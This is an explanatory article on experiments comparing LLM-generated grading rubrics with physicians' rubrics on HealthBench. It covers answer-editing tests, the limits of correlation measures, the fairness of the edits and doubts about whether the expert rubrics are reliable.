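The experiment used 105 HealthBench queries, 15 from each of the seven themes, and left out the benchmark's hardest subset. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers and made the edits. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each generated a rubric for every query. Gemini 3.8 Flash checked each criterion three times, and the majority verdict was used. Skalnes and colleagues ignored the criteria's point values and weighted all criteria equally, which at least keeps doubtful expert weights, like those RIFT's panel flagged, out of the results.

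| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Loses 55–70% of the expert criteria it had met |
| Fail the expert rubric | Loses 40–65% of the generated criteria it had met |
| Pass the generated rubric | Gains 11% of the unmet expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant share with the other two |
| Pass the expert rubric | Gains a significant share of the unmet generated criteria only with Qwen's rubrics |

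Passing Qwen's rubrics did not improve answers' scores on the expert rubrics. Opus 5's rubrics did significantly better than Qwen's on this measure but not significantly better than DeepSeek's, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish Opus 5 as the best source of training targets. When answers became worse by the experts' standard, their scores fell about 10 percentage points more on DeepSeek's rubrics than on the others.

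Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to change whether they met a single generated criterion. When the edit made an answer pass a criterion it had failed, the result under the expert rubric stayed the same for 82–87% of criteria. When the edit made an answer fail a criterion it had met, the result stayed the same for only 47–57%.

A simple mechanism could produce both ranges. Suppose a generated rubric has 20 criteria, of which 8 overlap with the expert rubric and 12 don't. GPT-5.6-Terra writes a good answer that meets 7 of the 8 overlapping criteria, because requirements that two independent writers both think of tend to be obvious. It also meets 7 of the other 12. Half of the 14 criteria it meets therefore have no counterpart in the expert rubric, compared with five of the six it fails (83%).

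In this invented example, the generated rubric can detect deterioration but is a poor target for improvement. If a developer changes a system prompt and the answers start to omit basic advice, both scores will fall because the answers will fail criteria that the two rubrics share. If the developer instead trains the model to raise the generated score, most of the points left to gain are for criteria that only the generated rubric contains. The same concern applies to the points that models have yet to earn on RubricHub.

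Yet training on generated rubrics has raised scores on physicians' criteria, by about a fifth in Rubricon's case. A small model may have more shared criteria left to learn than GPT-5.6-Terra does. But the asymmetry also appeared with answers from most other models tested, except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, so this may not be the whole explanation. Training can also teach general habits, such as asking for missing information, that satisfy expert criteria absent from the generated rubric. A minimal edit is designed to avoid such side effects. Skalnes and colleagues didn't train a model on the rubrics, so their measure may underestimate the gains from doing so.

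### Why correlations hid it

Skalnes and colleagues also evaluated the same rubrics with four older measures, including similarity of criteria and correlation of scores. All the results fell between 0.3 and 0.75, with few significant differences between the three generators. From these results, a developer would have concluded that the rubrics were mediocre and largely interchangeable. The similarity score also depended heavily on the definition of a match, falling from about 0.5 in the main test to 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

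A correlation of scores shows whether two rubrics rank existing answers alike. Suppose answers from four models meet 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the eight shared criteria and do equally well on all the others. The two rubrics then rank the answers identically, and their scores correlate perfectly. But a revision of the best answer could meet at most one more shared criterion and could fail up to seven that it now meets, which the correlation doesn't show. The usual panel of weak and strong models makes the problem worse, because much of the variation in scores comes from weak answers that miss the basics. Rubricon's correlations with expert rankings have the same limitation.

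### Whether the edits are a fair test

Making an answer fail a whole rubric takes much more drastic editing than making it pass. Edits to fail the generated rubric changed 339 words on average and cut the answer to 42% of its original length. Edits to pass it changed 78 words and made the answer 46% longer. Deleting more than half of an answer would probably make it fail many expert criteria whichever sentences were removed, so the 55–70% loss should be compared with the loss from equally large random deletions. Without that comparison, the figure probably overstates how well the generated rubrics track the experts'.

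The single-criterion edits are better matched, although edits that made an answer fail still changed about twice as many words as edits that made it pass (63 against 29). They also allow a comparison within the expert rubric. Making an answer fail an expert criterion it had met changed the result on at least one other expert criterion 53% of the time, compared with 29% when an answer was made to pass a criterion it had failed. Some asymmetry is therefore normal even among criteria that physicians wrote for the same conversation, because it is easier to break several things by accident than to fix them.

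The generated criteria still look different from the expert ones after allowing for this. Failing a generated criterion affected the expert rubric 43–53% of the time, nearly as often as one expert criterion affected another. Passing a generated criterion affected the expert rubric only 13–18% of the time, compared with 29% within the expert rubric. So the unmet generated criteria seem less related to what the physicians wanted.

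The model that wrote the answers also made all these edits. It may satisfy a criterion in a token way that a person would not, for example by adding a sentence that repeats the criterion's wording. A physician revising the same answer might improve several things at once.

### How far to trust the experts' rubrics

All these comparisons use the expert rubric as the standard, but one of the older tests casts doubt on that. It compares physicians' replies with deliberately poor ones written by a small Qwen model following the rubric for an unrelated question. The expert rubrics scored the physician's reply higher only about 60% of the time, counting ties as failures.

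Skalnes and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that physicians' replies are a gold standard. The poor replies may also have been better than intended, since they still met 41% of the expert criteria, compared with 58% for the same model's ordinary replies. In *RubricRAG*'s sample, physicians' replies earned an average of only 37% of the available points. Perhaps the physicians wrote short replies that left out useful advice, or perhaps the rubrics demand more than a good doctor would include. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would mean that experts over-constrain their rubrics too.

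RubricBench has a debatable case of this kind. For the savings question that gave no interest rate, the human rubric rules out any calculation based on guessed figures, while ReVeR's rubric allows a calculation with stated assumptions. Many users would find a clearly labelled example calculation helpful, so the generated criterion is arguably better.

Experts also leave out valid criteria. Farrow and colleagues inserted one medical error at a time into answers to HealthBench questions, without reference to the rubrics. They measured how often the original answer outscored the altered one, counting ties as half. The result was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Ties were the most common outcome, so most errors didn't lower the score. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the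 errors the rubrics caught least often, even though the reviewers agreed they mattered.

This result also limits what we can conclude when a rubric detects deterioration. Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to fail particular criteria, but a real fault may not violate any of them, because physicians cannot list every wrong number that a model might write. In one of Farrow and colleagues' examples, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose received practically the same score as the safe version.

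Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for the failures RIFT describes in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians. A majority of five model judges found a missing criterion in 89.1% of conversations and classed 55.9% of the physicians' criteria as misaligned or rigid. These percentages are weak evidence, because the judges agreed only weakly on which criteria were faulty (average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30) and there were no human labels to check their judgments against.

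A more reliable finding is that the wording of expert criteria can shift models' absolute scores. Criteria of the form "at least one of the following" give full points for a single item. Dixit and Hosseini split these and similar bundles into separate criteria and had the same verifier mark the same answers again. The scores of six models fell by about 1 to 3 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

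These omissions make the figure of 82–87% harder to interpret. Skalnes and colleagues call a generated criterion irrelevant if passing it doesn't change the score on the expert rubric. That covers a pointless demand for a disclaimer, but it would also cover a sound check on a drug dose that the physicians hadn't thought to include. In RubricBench, people who followed generated rubrics often chose the worse answer, as judged by preference labels that didn't come from the rubrics. This suggests that pointless demands are common, but most of the requests in RubricBench aren't medical, and Gemini wrote the generated rubrics that people followed.

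Physicians could help settle the question by reading the unmatched criteria and marking the ones they would accept. Repeating the experiment outside medicine would also be useful. A medical answer can always include another warning or symptom, so two rubric writers could easily list different criteria. A request with a narrower purpose, such as the tenant's email, might have fewer criteria that only one writer would think of.
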